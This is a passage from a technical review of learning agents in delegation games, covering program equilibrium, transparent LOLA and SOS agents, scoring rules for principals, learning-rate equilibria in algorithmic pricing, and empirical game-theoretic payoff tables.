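In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simpler solution, a program called epsilonGroundedFairBot. With a small probability epsilon, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and makes the same move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without simulating, which takes about 1/epsilon runs on average. Every earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

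The two programs no longer need identical source code. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that epsilonGroundedFairBot and a proof-based program also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. One weakness that matters for learning is that epsilonGroundedFairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely exploit them.

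### Hutter's transparent agents

Hutter turned this program into a policy that an agent can learn. In the prisoner's dilemma the policy consists of four probabilities:

| Probability | Meaning | Value in epsilonGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|
| z | Predicting the other agent before acting | 1 − epsilon |
| v | Cooperating when acting without a prediction | 1 |
| g | Cooperating after predicting cooperation | 1 |
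| h | Cooperating after predicting defection | 0 |

The agents may learn any values, except that z cannot exceed 1 − epsilon. This forces every agent to sometimes act without a prediction, which keeps them from predicting each other's predictions endlessly. Hutter set epsilon to 0.001.

Let x and y again be the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. Agent 1 cooperates with probability

x = (1 − z)v + z(yg + (1 − y)h)

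This has the form x = q₁ + r₁y, where

q = (1 − z)v + zh

r = z(g − h)

For agent 2, y = q₂ + r₂x. Substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Hutter's general formula uses matrices to do the same for games with any number of moves. The q and r here work just as they do in Wolfe and Plotkin's reactive policies, so an agent again gains by cooperating more only if the other agent's r exceeds one third.

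For two copies of epsilonGroundedFairBot, q is 0.001 and r is 0.999. The numerator is 0.001 × 1.999 = 0.001999, and the denominator is 1 − 0.998001 = 0.001999, so x is exactly 1 and both agents cooperate with certainty. Against an unconditional defector, q₂ and r₂ are zero, so x is 0.001. The defector earns 10.03 and epsilonGroundedFairBot earns 9.99.

More generally, any agent that cooperates with probability y against epsilonGroundedFairBot earns

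10 − 10y + 30(0.001 + 0.999y) = 10.03 + 19.97y

which is highest when y is 1. A pair of these agents is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the delegation game, even when principals receive only the payoff of one final round. Switching to defection at the last update no longer helps, because the other agent predicts the policy that actually plays that round.

These are finished programs, however, and they never learn anything. Hutter's experiments tested whether learning agents arrive at something similar by themselves.

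### What the agents learned

Each run started with all four probabilities near one half and lasted 1,000 updates, with an alpha of 1. The agents computed their gradients from the formula above, so each had full access to the other's parameters. Hutter repeated every setting 100 times.

Naive learners ended in mutual defection, although they could predict each other as well as any other agents could. According to the formula, this happens because g and h are nearly equal at the start, so r is close to zero, far below the one third that would make cooperating worthwhile. A naive learner also has no reason to raise its own r.

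The shape term gives LOLA agents such a reason. Hutter gave both agents the same opponent learning rate, eta, and tried seven values:

| eta (with alpha at 1) | Result for two LOLA agents |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically naive, nearly always mutual defection |
| 0.3 to 1 | Mutual cooperation increasingly likely |
| 3 | Mutual cooperation almost guaranteed |
| 10 to 100 | Other outcomes more common again, but mutual cooperation still the most likely |

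Pairs of SOS agents, and LOLA agents matched with SOS agents, produced similar results. According to Hutter, the decline at high values of eta occurs because a large eta amounts to assuming that the other agent will keep moving in its current direction for a long time, which becomes a bad assumption.

The peak may not stay at about three times the learning rate in other settings. Hutter kept alpha at 1 in every experiment, so the results don't show whether the best eta rises and falls with alpha. The size of the payoffs also matters, because dividing every payoff by ten would have the same effect on LOLA agents as dividing both alpha and eta by ten. Hutter chose large payoffs so that one agent's step would noticeably change the other's gradient.

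With eta and alpha both at 1, the higher-scoring agent of each pair averaged 29.19 in the final game and the other averaged 28.74. These averages imply that the agents cooperated about 95% of the time, and that the higher-scoring agent cooperated only about one percentage point less than its partner. But the standard deviations were 2.14 and 3.19, so some runs ended noticeably worse. Payoffs also kept fluctuating after the first 200 updates, and Hutter concluded that the agents had not reached an equilibrium and were still trying to exploit each other.

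Both agents kept cooperating for the full 1,000 updates even when one used an eta of 3 and the other an eta of 1, and the agent with the higher eta earned no more on average.

### Similar payoffs from different policies

The two agents received almost the same payoff but learned different policies. Both nearly always cooperated when the other was predicted to cooperate. The agent with the higher payoff often defected when it acted without a prediction. The other agent acted without a prediction fairly often, and it often cooperated even when its opponent was predicted to defect. Small differences in the starting parameters determined which agent learned which policy.

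Hutter's heuristic explanation begins with the effect of small errors. Suppose agent 2 plays like epsilonGroundedFairBot 99% of the time and picks a move at random otherwise. If agent 1 is an exact epsilonGroundedFairBot, the formula gives an x of only 0.58 and a payoff of 21.6, because a chain of predictions can be hundreds of steps long and a random defection anywhere in it tends to spread all the way up. An unconditional cooperator would earn 29.85 against the same agent 2, because it never passes a defection on.

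Near epsilonGroundedFairBot, an agent therefore gains by becoming more forgiving. If it forgives too much, its r falls below one third and the other agent gains by defecting more, which it can do by cooperating less when it acts without a prediction. The forgiving agent's shape term then pushes it back towards reciprocity. In the end, one agent is somewhat too generous and the other gains slightly from this.

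A larger epsilon would shorten the chains and so make the agents less sensitive to errors. With an epsilon of 0.1 and the same 1% of random moves, x would be 0.98 instead of 0.58. The agents would also lose more to defectors, though with these payoffs the loss is only 1 point per game.

### Why cooperation between naive learners decays

Hutter also tested whether naive learners could keep cooperating if they started with a cooperative strategy. These agents started close to epsilonGroundedFairBot, with z, v and g at about 95% and h at about 5%. Two naive learners cooperated at high rates early on, but their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates. Two LOLA agents with the same start kept cooperating for all 1,000 updates.

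At this starting point r is about 0.86, so each agent gains by cooperating more, and a naive learner does so in every way it can. It has little room to raise v or g, which are already near 1, but it can raise h, so that it forgives more predicted defections, or lower z, so that it cooperates without looking more often. Both changes reduce its r, and the naive gradient does not include the effect of that reduction.

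Cooperation between naive learners thus undermines itself. Each agent learns to cooperate unconditionally because its partner rewards cooperation, and then it stops rewarding its partner for cooperating. Once r is below one third, the partner's gradient points towards defection. In Hutter's runs, z fell and then g fell. The LOLA agents also became more forgiving, but their z stayed near 1 and h stayed low enough to keep cooperation worthwhile.

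Part of the problem is that epsilonGroundedFairBot treats unconditional cooperators as well as it treats copies of itself. Every policy that is certain to cooperate with it earns the same 30, so a naive learner has no incentive to remain fully reciprocal.

A different form of transparency makes cooperation easier for naive learners to sustain. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees only one noisy number, which measures how differently the two policies behave. A policy can cooperate when this number is below some threshold. An agent that raises its own threshold to become more forgiving also becomes less similar to its partner, which makes the partner defect more. In a simple version of the game, with large enough gains from cooperation and evenly distributed noise, equal thresholds within the range of the noise are a strict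 equilibrium, so an agent that changes its threshold alone does worse.

The researchers then trained neural networks in a harder single-round dilemma, where each player gets −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns learning a best response to each other. Like the naive gradient, this method ignores the other network's learning. From random starting policies, none of 26 runs led to cooperation. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate with similar policies. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks had cooperated almost fully before they were trained against each other, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. LOLA could also learn to cooperate in this game,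 though less reliably than the pretrained networks.

### Prediction compared with repetition

epsilonGroundedFairBot makes cooperation worthwhile only if 30 × (1 − epsilon) exceeds 10. This is the condition for tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with 1 − epsilon in place of gamma. The losses to a constant defector also match, since epsilonGroundedFairBot loses 10 × epsilon and tit-for-tat loses an average of 10 × (1 − gamma) per round. Oesterheld based the program on this analogy, in which the unconditional move corresponds to the first round and each prediction corresponds to looking at the previous round.

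Hutter lists some differences between a repeated game and a single game played by agents that predict each other's moves. A memory-one policy in a repeated game can react to both players' last moves, but a predicting agent reacts only to the other player's, so it cannot play win-stay, lose-shift. Predicted moves have no payoffs, unlike the rounds of a repeated game. Players in a repeated game also share one history, while each predicting agent follows its own chain of predictions, which may be longer or shorter than the other's.

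None of this changed the main result. In Hutter's repeated games, mutual cooperation was the most likely outcome for values of eta from about 1 to 10, with payoffs averaged per round to keep them on the same scale. The comparison suggests that cooperation depends mainly on policies that can respond to the other agent and learning that takes the influence of those policies into account. Whether the agents respond to past moves or to predicted ones seems to matter less. If so, two firms that refuse to reveal their algorithms might get a similar result from a final game with many rounds, provided their agents still know enough about each other to shape each other's learning during training.

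### How realistic is mutual prediction?

Hutter's agents have far better access to each other than most competitors would allow. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld pointed out that trading firms have good reason to hide how their programs work, but that a charity might be willing to publish the code it uses to decide on donations. Laws and constitutions similarly make institutions partly predictable.

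Learning to predict the opponent is another obstacle. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a neural network that reads another network of the same size needs an input at least as large as itself, and they knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks this way. Hutter avoided the problem by building the ability to predict into the agents, which left them only four numbers to learn. The experiments therefore show that opponent-aware agents can learn to use predictions well, but they don't test whether agents could learn to make those predictions.

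In larger markets, an agent that predicts two others, each of which predicts two others in turn, starts a tree of predictions that may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this for programs that share a source of random numbers, which lets them agree on how deep the predictions go.

Partial transparency may be enough for cooperation, though. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that showing players a single number allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access, provided the number measures the right kind of difference between them. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program a set of probabilities for which program it might be facing. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more informative probabilities increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged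 when successful programs spread through a population.

Language models already respond to this kind of information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Without any information about the other player, all but the oldest model defected almost every time. Given a similarity score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, and never at the highest scores.

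Superrational arguments became more common in the models' written reasoning as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models rarely showed concern for the players' total payoff, so they seem to have cooperated because they expected it to benefit them. Whether it would depends on the score, which they judged poorly. Some cooperated after learning only that a score existed, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were pure noise. A principal who could fake a high score might get such agents to cooperate without giving any cooperation in return.

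## How principals are scored: the final game or the whole of training

Hutter's principals receive the payoff of one game played after 1,000 updates, so payoffs during training don't count. For most firms, they would. A pricing algorithm makes or loses money while it learns, so an agent that eventually does well may still be a bad choice if it learns too slowly.

### The scoring rules

Let u(k) be a principal's expected payoff in the game that follows update k, and let K be the number of updates. Write A(K) for the average of u(1), u(2) and so on up to u(K). The main scoring rules are then:

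| Scoring rule | What the principal receives |
|---|---|
| Final game | u(K) |
| Plain sum | u(1) + u(2) + … + u(K) |
| Discounted sum | (1 − d) × (u(1) + d × u(2) + d² × u(3) + …) |
| Long-run average | The limit of A(K) as K grows without end |
| Several horizons | w₁ × A(K₁) + w₂ × A(K₂) + … |

The plain sum and the average A(K) rank agents in the same order when K is the same for all of them. The discount factor d applies across updates, while gamma applies across the rounds within one repeated game. Multiplying by 1 − d keeps the discounted score on the scale of a single game. This score depends mostly on about the first 1/(1 − d) games, or 100 games if d is 0.99.

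The last rule suits a principal who doesn't know how long the agents will play. The weights add up to one and can represent the probabilities of different horizons. Early games count for more because they are part of every average. With equal weights on horizons of 100 and 10,000 games, the first 100 games get just over half the total weight.

### Why the choice often makes little difference

Hutter remarks that, if training is long enough, the results don't change much when principals receive the sum of all payoffs instead of the last one. Suppose two agents each start with a payoff of 20, which is what they earn when both cooperate half the time, and their payoffs rise evenly to 29 over 200 updates. Compared with earning 29 from the start, each principal loses an average of about 4.5 points per game during the rise, or 900 points in total. The loss stops growing after that, so it averages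 0.9 points per game over 1,000 games and 0.09 over 10,000.

By this arithmetic, 1,000 updates may not be quite enough. Many of the gaps between the agents that Hutter compared are smaller than 0.9 points, so the ranking of agents that learn at different speeds could change. Summing also smooths out fluctuations in payoffs, which continued late into training in these experiments and make a final-game score depend on when training stops. The expected payoff may be much the same either way, but a principal who plays only once and dislikes risk would probably prefer the sum.

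The argument assumes that payoffs settle at different levels for different agents. If two agents both end up earning 10, the early phase is still a vanishing share of each average, but it accounts for the entire difference between the two averages.

### When the faster learner wins

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the ranking of two agents can flip. Both start at a payoff of 20. The slow agent climbs evenly to 29 in 200 updates, and the fast one climbs to 28 in 20. Once K is at least 200, their totals are approximately

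slow agent: 29K − 900

fast agent: 28K − 80

The fast agent has the higher total payoff over training only if training lasts fewer than 820 updates. Under final-game scoring, the slow agent takes the lead at about update 178, when its current payoff passes 28. The two scoring rules therefore favour different agents when training lasts between about 178 and 820 updates.

The break-even point is the difference in early losses divided by the difference in settled payoffs. If the early losses were the same but the settled payoffs were only 0.1 apart, the slow agent would need 8,200 updates to catch up. With discounting, the slow agent wins only if d is above about 0.9987, a horizon of roughly 750 games.

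Uncertainty about the horizon can matter even more, and its effect depends on whether the principal cares about averages or totals. Suppose the agents will play either 100 games or 10,000. The fast agent's average is 4.95 points higher over the short horizon, and the slow agent's is 0.92 points higher over the long one. A principal who weights the two averages by their probabilities should send the slow agent only if the long horizon has a probability above 84%. For a principal who maximises the expected total, that threshold falls to about 5%, because the long horizon contains a hundred times as many games.

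*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) gives a simulated example of the same trade-off. Its agents learn a simple repeated game and explore less as training goes on. One agent reduced its exploration so quickly that it might not settle on a single equilibrium. Over a million iterations, it still earned around 17% more in total than an agent that reached the optimum more slowly.

Exploration is one of the main reasons the scoring rule matters for Q-learners, which have to try moves that look bad to find out whether they are. Carissimo and colleagues point out that bad moves made while exploring don't count against an agent scored only on its final behaviour, but they do lower the score of an agent scored on every round. They list four earlier studies of Q-learning in price competition between two firms, three of which judged the agents only after learning, so exploration in those three amounted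 to a "costless pre-game".

Their review also suggests that this affects what researchers conclude about the prisoner's dilemma. One study of play during learning found noisy coordination between Q-learners. Another study, of play in the limit, proved convergence to cooperation, but only for a narrow range of settings. These results are compatible, but a principal who is also scored on the learning period would gain less from the second result than its headline suggests.

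The length of deployment also matters for agents that are already trained. In earlier pricing experiments that Luo and colleagues discuss, high prices sometimes faded when trained agents met new partners and returned only after about 40,000 rounds. In their own simulations, they scored pretrained agents on every round while the agents kept adapting, and Q-learners colluded less when the horizon was shorter.

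### Long-run averages and the cost of waiting

A long-run average, at the other extreme, ignores every temporary loss, however large. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should use this objective when it tries to influence how another agent learns. LOLA considers only one or a few of the other agent's updates. A discounted objective extends further ahead but gives little weight to anything far beyond 1/(1 − d) steps. Both can lead an agent to give up a better long-run outcome because it takes too long to reach.

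They tested this in a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players want to go to the same concert but prefer different ones. The agent's opponent was a Q-learner that initially preferred Stravinsky. An agent trained on the long-run average kept choosing Bach and accepted payoffs of zero until the Q-learner's estimate for Stravinsky fell below its estimate for Bach, after which the agent earned 2 per round. An agent that also modelled the Q-learner's learning, but maximised a discounted return, often settled for Stravinsky. None of the discount factors they tried fixed this, and learning became unstable as the factor approached 1.

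Whether a principal should want such a patient agent depends on how long the wait is. Suppose that going along with Stravinsky gives a payoff of 1 per round, and that holding out gives 0 for n rounds and 2 per round after that. On a plain sum, holding out is better only if the game lasts more than 2n rounds. On a discounted sum, it is better only if 2dⁿ is above 1, so with a d of 0.99 the wait can last at most 68 rounds. On the long-run average, holding out is better for any finite n.

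Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is indifferent between fast and slow routes to the same eventual behaviour. It is useful for defining what they call an active equilibrium, a set of policies and update rules in which no agent can raise its long-run average by changing its own. For the agents they actually built, they added a preference for losing less along the way. (Other methods train an agent on its total return over an opponent's whole learning lifetime, which builds summed scoring into the training itself.)

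### The last update

Final-game scoring has another weakness, which is that an agent can shape the other throughout training and then switch to defection in the last update. This always works if policies are plain probabilities. Transparency helps, but how much it helps depends on how forgiving the other agent has become. Write q, as before, for the probability that it cooperates with a constant defector. For an agent that almost always predicts, q is nearly the same as its probability of forgiving a predicted defection. Switching to defection then earns

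10 + 30q

Switching to defection beats the 30 from mutual cooperation only if q, the share of predicted defections that the other agent forgives, exceeds two thirds. The defector gets 22 if the agent forgives 40%, which makes switching a mistake, and 34 if it forgives 80%.

The two-thirds threshold is equivalent to the one-third threshold on reciprocity. An agent that always cooperates with cooperators has a reciprocity r of 1 − q, and its opponent gains by cooperating only if r exceeds one third, which means q must be below two thirds. So the last-minute switch is profitable exactly when the other agent has already stopped rewarding cooperation.

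A principal who knows the stopping date could send an agent that cooperates until the other's q is high enough and then defects once. Hutter's agents probably have some protection against this. The more forgiving agent in a typical pair has the higher q, but its shape term pushes it back towards reciprocity if q rises too far. Naive learners are easier to exploit because they tend to become more forgiving while their partners cooperate.

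Summed scoring makes the trick much less valuable. A single defection against a full cooperator gains 10 points, which is only 0.01 per game over 1,000 games. Defecting earlier may gain more, depending on how quickly the other agent reacts. Suppose the other agent starts at full cooperation and lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1 after each game against a defector. Defecting then earns 40, 37, 34 and 31 in successive games before falling below the 30 earned by cooperating, so it is best to defect in the last four games, for a total gain of 22. If the other agent lowers its probability by only 0.01 each time, defecting is worthwhile in the last 34 games and gains about 172. A slow learner is therefore easier to exploit near the end, but the gain is still below 0.2 points per game.

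Summing payoffs over training doesn't by itself produce an exact equilibrium with cooperation, because even a small gain from deviating rules one out. If the principals know K, may send any agent and cannot rely on transparency, backward induction applies to the summed payoff just as it does to the payoff from the final game.

A better remedy is to hide the stopping date. Suppose that after each game, training continues with probability d and otherwise ends, and the principals receive only the payoff of whichever game turns out to be the last. Game k is the last one with probability (1 − d) × dᵏ⁻¹, so the expected score is

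(1 − d) × (u(1) + d × u(2) + d² × u(3) + …)

which is the discounted sum. In other words, final-game scoring with a random end gives principals the same incentives as discounted scoring over the whole of training. If the last game is instead equally likely to be any of K games, and the agents get no warning, the expected score is the plain average.

If the end is random, agents can sustain cooperation by responding to each other across updates. A rule that copies the other agent's last policy makes cooperation worthwhile if 30d exceeds 10, the same condition as for tit-for-tat in a repeated game. Slower responses require a higher d. Against the agent that lowers its cooperation by 0.01 per game, constant defection beats constant cooperation unless d is above about 0.973. Many real markets have no announced last day, and Luo and colleagues likewise assume their players don't know when the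 game ends.

### When every agent ends in the same place

The scoring rule matters most when all the available agents eventually earn the same. This happens in the pricing game of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, where two firms send naive learners and choose only their alphas. Cooperating in this game means keeping the price high.

The model runs in continuous time, so the discounted score is an integral:

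W₁ = lambda × ∫ e^(−lambda × t) × u₁(t) dt

Here u₁(t) is firm 1's profit at time t, and lambda is the discount rate, which is higher for less patient firms. Let x and y be the agents' probabilities of setting the high price. They change at the rates

dx/dt = −(alpha₁ / 2) × (P − S + yD)

dy/dt = −(alpha₂ / 2) × (P − S + xD)

where

D = (T − R) − (P − S)

The factor of one half arises because each agent adjusts two probabilities that must sum to one. The expressions in brackets always lie between P − S and T − R, which are both positive. Both agents' probabilities of cooperating therefore fall to zero, whatever the learning rates.

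After long enough training, final-game scoring gives every firm a payoff of P for every positive rate alpha, so no firm has a reason to prefer one rate over another. Scoring by the long-run average produces the same tie. Discounted scoring breaks the tie, because firms earn more than P while their payoffs are falling to P, and they can influence how long the fall takes.

(The tie also depends on having only two agents whose policies cannot react to each other. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations of reactive agents, learning rates changed the destination too.)

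### Why faster is sometimes better

The sign of D determines how one firm's learning rate affects the other firm's agent. T − R is a firm's gain from lowering its price when its rival's price is high, and P − S is its gain from doing so when the rival's price is low.

If D is positive, undercutting is more tempting against a high-price rival. When agent 1 lowers its price quickly, agent 2 has less to gain from doing the same, so it lowers its own price more slowly. Firm 1 benefits both from reaching the low price sooner and from facing a high-price rival for longer. Economists call this case strategic substitutes.

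In their first theorem, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if D is positive or zero and both agents start with some chance of setting the high price, no pair of finite learning rates is an equilibrium. Each firm gains by raising its own learning rate, alpha, whatever the other firm does. If there is a highest possible rate, both firms choose it.

The running payoffs lie exactly on the boundary. T − R and P − S are both 10, so D is zero and neither agent's learning speed affects how the other learns. Firm 1 earns 10 − 10x + 30y. A higher alpha₁ shrinks the −10x term sooner and leaves y unchanged, so firm 1 always does better with a faster agent. The same is true for firm 2, but each firm loses more from the other's speed than it gains from its own.

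### Why slower can be better

If D is negative, a firm gains more from lowering its price when its rival's price is already low. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues associate this case, called strategic complements, with markets that have capacity limits, tipping points or strong brand loyalty. In this case, a firm whose agent learns quickly makes the rival's agent learn quickly too, which shortens the time the firm can profit from the rival's high price.

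Their proof begins without discounting, where the trade-off takes a simple form. Let x₀ be agent 1's starting probability, and let Y be the area under the curve of y over time, which measures how long and how often the rival keeps its price high. Firm 1's total profit in excess of P is

(T − P) × Y − x₀² / alpha₁

The second term is the cost of firm 1's own high prices. A higher alpha₁ reduces this cost, but it also reduces Y if D is negative.

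In the numerical example, T = 9, R = 8, P = −1 and S = −3. T − R is 1 and P − S is 2, so D is −1. Both agents start with a 0.9 probability of setting the high price, and the discount rate is 1. While agent 1's probability is still 0.9, the bracket in agent 2's equation is 1.1. Once agent 1 always sets the low price, the bracket is 2, so agent 2 lowers its own probability almost twice as fast.

If firm 2 chooses an alpha of 1, firm 1's best reply is about 0.908, slightly slower than its rival. Going much faster would reduce firm 1's profit. Solving the equations for this example gives it a discounted profit of about 2.5 if it matches the rival's alpha of 1, but only 2.1 if it goes straight to the low price. Firm 2 then has a reason to slow down too, and the two best replies meet at an alpha of about 0.479 for both firms.

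The same equations show what the firms earn at different common rates:

| Alpha used by both firms | Discounted profit of each |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 7.0 |
| 0.479 (equilibrium) | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 |
| Unlimited | −1.0 |

Both firms would do better if they agreed on a lower rate, so choosing a learning rate is itself a dilemma. The firms still do much better than in the immediate price war one might expect from reasoning about a dominant strategy in the final game, but their customers do worse because they pay high prices for longer.

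### When a slow equilibrium exists

The second theorem gives conditions for an equilibrium of this kind when D is negative. It uses two ratios:

a = (T − R) / (P − S)

b = (T − P) / (P − S)

The first compares the two gains from lowering the price. The second measures how much a low-price firm loses when its rival also switches to the low price. The theorem requires that

b > 2(1 − a)² / (4a − a² − 3 − 2 ln a)

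and that b is not exactly equal to a constant of about 2.13, where the method of proof breaks down. The right-hand side rises with a, so a greater temptation to undercut has to come with a greater loss from a rival's acceleration. In the example, a is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 3.7 and b is 5, so the condition holds.

Every such game has a range of equal starting probabilities from which both firms choose the same finite alpha in equilibrium, and either firm would do strictly worse by switching to any other rate. The theorem doesn't establish how wide the range is. In the example, the range begins at about 0.82, and there is numerical evidence that an equilibrium also exists at 0.9.

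Without discounting, each firm in the example would want its agent to be slower than the other's when both start at 0.9. Discounting stops the firms from making their agents ever slower, because the loss from keeping one's own price high comes early and counts in full, while the gain from a slower rival comes later and counts for less.

The equilibrium alpha is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient firms choose slower agents. The proportionality holds because doubling the discount rate and both agents' learning rates only runs the same process at twice the speed. If lambda in the example fell from 1 to 0.1, the equilibrium alpha would fall from 0.479 to 0.0479, and each firm's discounted profit would still be 4.3.

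This limits how far Hutter's remark about long training applies. For a fixed pair of agents, the early phase matters less as the principals become more patient. But if principals can choose agents to suit their patience, more patient principals may choose agents with a longer early phase, and that phase's share of the score need not shrink.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also examine how the equilibrium rate alpha changes as D moves closer to zero, with P − S and T − P held fixed. This change weakens the link between the agents. When b is above 2.13, firms go slowly mainly to avoid triggering a reaction from the rival's agent. The weaker link reduces that risk, so alpha rises. When b is below 2.13, firms go slowly mainly to prolong the period of high prices for both. The weaker link makes each firm's high price less effective at holding the other agent back, so firms go even slower to compensate.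 Under the theorem's condition, this second case can arise only if a is below about one third.

Competition authorities therefore can't rely only on checking where pricing algorithms end up. Both firms in the model use simple algorithms that cannot punish or reward a rival and are certain to reach the competitive price eventually. The firms can still keep prices high for a long time just by setting a low learning rate.

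But the effect depends on prices starting high. In the example, firms that don't discount and whose agents start below about 0.82 would each want to learn faster than the other. In this model, slow learning can only preserve high prices that already exist. The researchers suggest letting firms choose the starting probabilities as well, which might give them a reason to start close to mutual cooperation and then learn slowly.

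## The choice of a learning rule as a game between principals

In the pricing game of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, the principals' payoffs follow from equations. For most learning agents nobody has such equations, so researchers estimate the payoffs by simulation. They fix a menu of agents, let every pair on it train together many times, and use the average payoffs as the payoff table of the principals' game. An agent's best reply is the agent on the menu that earns the most against it, and two agents that are best replies to each other form an equilibrium.

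This method is known as empirical game-theoretic analysis. The averages are noisy, so an agent may look like the best reply by luck. The equilibrium also holds only among the agents on the menu, and a principal might do better with one that nobody simulated.

### Hutter's table

Hutter made such a table for transparent LOLA agents that differ only in eta, the step size they assume for the other agent's update. The training and the single final game are the same as in Hutter's other experiments with these agents. Each entry is the payoff of the principal whose eta is on the left, averaged over 100 runs. The margins of error (two standard errors) range from 0.37 to 1.56 and are widest when both agents use an eta of 30.

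| | Other's eta = 1 | Other's eta = 3 | Other's eta = 10 | Other's eta = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **eta = 1** | 28.80 | 29.55 | 29.50 | 29.71 |
| **eta = 3** | 29.37 | 29.79 | 29.08 | 29.58 |
| **eta = 10** | 29.41 | 28.70 | 28.98 | 27.59 |
| **eta = 30** | 29.14 | 29.59 | 27.99 | 23.89 |

An eta of 3 is within error of the best reply in every column. It is the best reply to itself, and in the other columns its average is at most 0.42 below the highest. Hutter calls such intermediate values close to dominant. If both principals choose 3, each earns 29.79, almost the 30 for mutual cooperation. Cooperation is the normal result in this delegation game, even though defection is dominant in the underlying game.

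An eta of 1, however, is also within error of the best reply in every column, so the table doesn't strongly favor 3. If we ignore the error in the averages, there is one equilibrium in which both principals choose 3 and another in which one chooses 1 and the other 10. Both principals earn at least 29.4 in either equilibrium. The only clearly bad replies are 10 and 30 against an opponent that uses 30.

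One might expect principals to keep raising eta, each hoping to outwit the other. These payoffs give them no reason to. Against an eta of 3, neither 10 nor 30 earns more than 3 does. Against an eta of 30, the best reply is the lowest value on the menu, which earns 29.71, while matching the 30 earns only 23.89. A principal who escalates alone gains nothing, and two who escalate together lose about six points each. (The corresponding table for the game of chicken is far less peaceful.)

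The menu omits naive learners and fixed programs such as an unconditional defector. Alpha never varies, and Hutter put LOLA and SOS agents in separate tables, so a principal cannot answer one with the other. The defector is probably the most important omission. As before, it would come out ahead only if the other agent still cooperated with it about two thirds of the time at the end of training. A LOLA agent that has spent 1,000 updates losing to a defector seems unlikely to cooperate that often, but Hutter didn't run the match.

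### The tandem game

In the tandem game, the principals' choice goes wrong even though the menu has only two agents, LOLA and SOS. The payoffs, as before, are

V₁ = 2x − (x + y)²

V₂ = 2y − (x + y)²

Let s stand for x + y. A LOLA agent expects the other to take one naive step, which would change y by eta × (2 − 2s). The sum it expects after that step is therefore

s′ = (1 − 2 eta)s + 2 eta

Agent 1 wants to maximise 2x − (s′)². If it raises x by one unit, it expects s′ to rise by only 1 − 2 eta, because the other agent should partly give way. The slope of its payoff is

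2 − 2(1 − 2 eta)s′

which is zero when s′ = 1 / (1 − 2 eta). Solving for s gives the place where two LOLA agents stop:

s = (1 − 2 eta + 4 eta²) / (1 − 2 eta)²

With an eta of 0.1, s is 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.31. (The small-step approximation gave 4/3.)

The total payoff is

V₁ + V₂ = 2s − 2s² = 1/2 − 2(s − 1/2)²

For two LOLA agents, the total is about −0.82. Two SOS agents stop at s = 1, like naive learners, and their total is 0. Hutter's paper has 1/8 in place of the first 1/2. This must be a mistake, because it would give the SOS agents −0.375. The argument still holds, because the total falls as s rises above one half.

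When LOLA meets SOS, there is no point at which both agents stop, because the SOS agent stops only at s = 1 and the LOLA agent only at about s = 1.31. With s between these values, the LOLA agent keeps raising its variable and the SOS agent keeps lowering its own to compensate. Throughout training, every update raises the LOLA agent's payoff and lowers the SOS agent's. LOLA exploited SOS in this way in Hutter's 100 simulated runs, with alpha and eta both at 0.1.

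LOLA is therefore the better choice against either agent, yet two principals who both choose it do worse than two who both choose SOS. The choice between the algorithms is itself a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects competing principals to end up with LOLA unless they can coordinate. Letcher and colleagues designed SOS to correct LOLA's arrogance, but a principal who switches to SOS alone gets a lower payoff than by keeping LOLA.

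### LOLA against simpler and more sophisticated learners

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the principals' interests align with the common interest. Foerster and colleagues matched naive learners, LOLA agents and second-order LOLA agents, which assume that the other agent uses LOLA. All used exact gradients and an alpha of 0.5. The payoffs below are per round and for the agent on the left. Full cooperation would earn −1 and mutual defection −2.

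| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | Not reported |

A principal who switches from a naive learner to LOLA gains 0.71 against a naive opponent and 0.50 against a LOLA opponent. A LOLA agent earns more than its opponent when that opponent is naive, but it earns still more when its opponent also uses LOLA. A second-order agent earns 0.13 less than a first-order one against LOLA, and it also does worse against naive learners.

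LOLA is thus the best reply to LOLA among these learning rules, so both principals choosing LOLA is an equilibrium. This holds whatever the missing payoff is for two second-order agents playing each other. If that payoff were at least −1.14, both principals choosing second-order agents would also be an equilibrium.

Every agent here follows some kind of gradient. Foerster and colleagues warned that an opponent using a global search might still exploit LOLA. They reasoned that since LOLA exploits naive learners, something should be able to exploit LOLA, unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium strategy.

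They also ran a round-robin tournament against older learning algorithms, with 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds for each pair. The other entrants were

- a Q-learner that ignores the other agent;
- a Q-learner that estimates values for pairs of moves;
- policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts probability towards the move with the highest estimated value;
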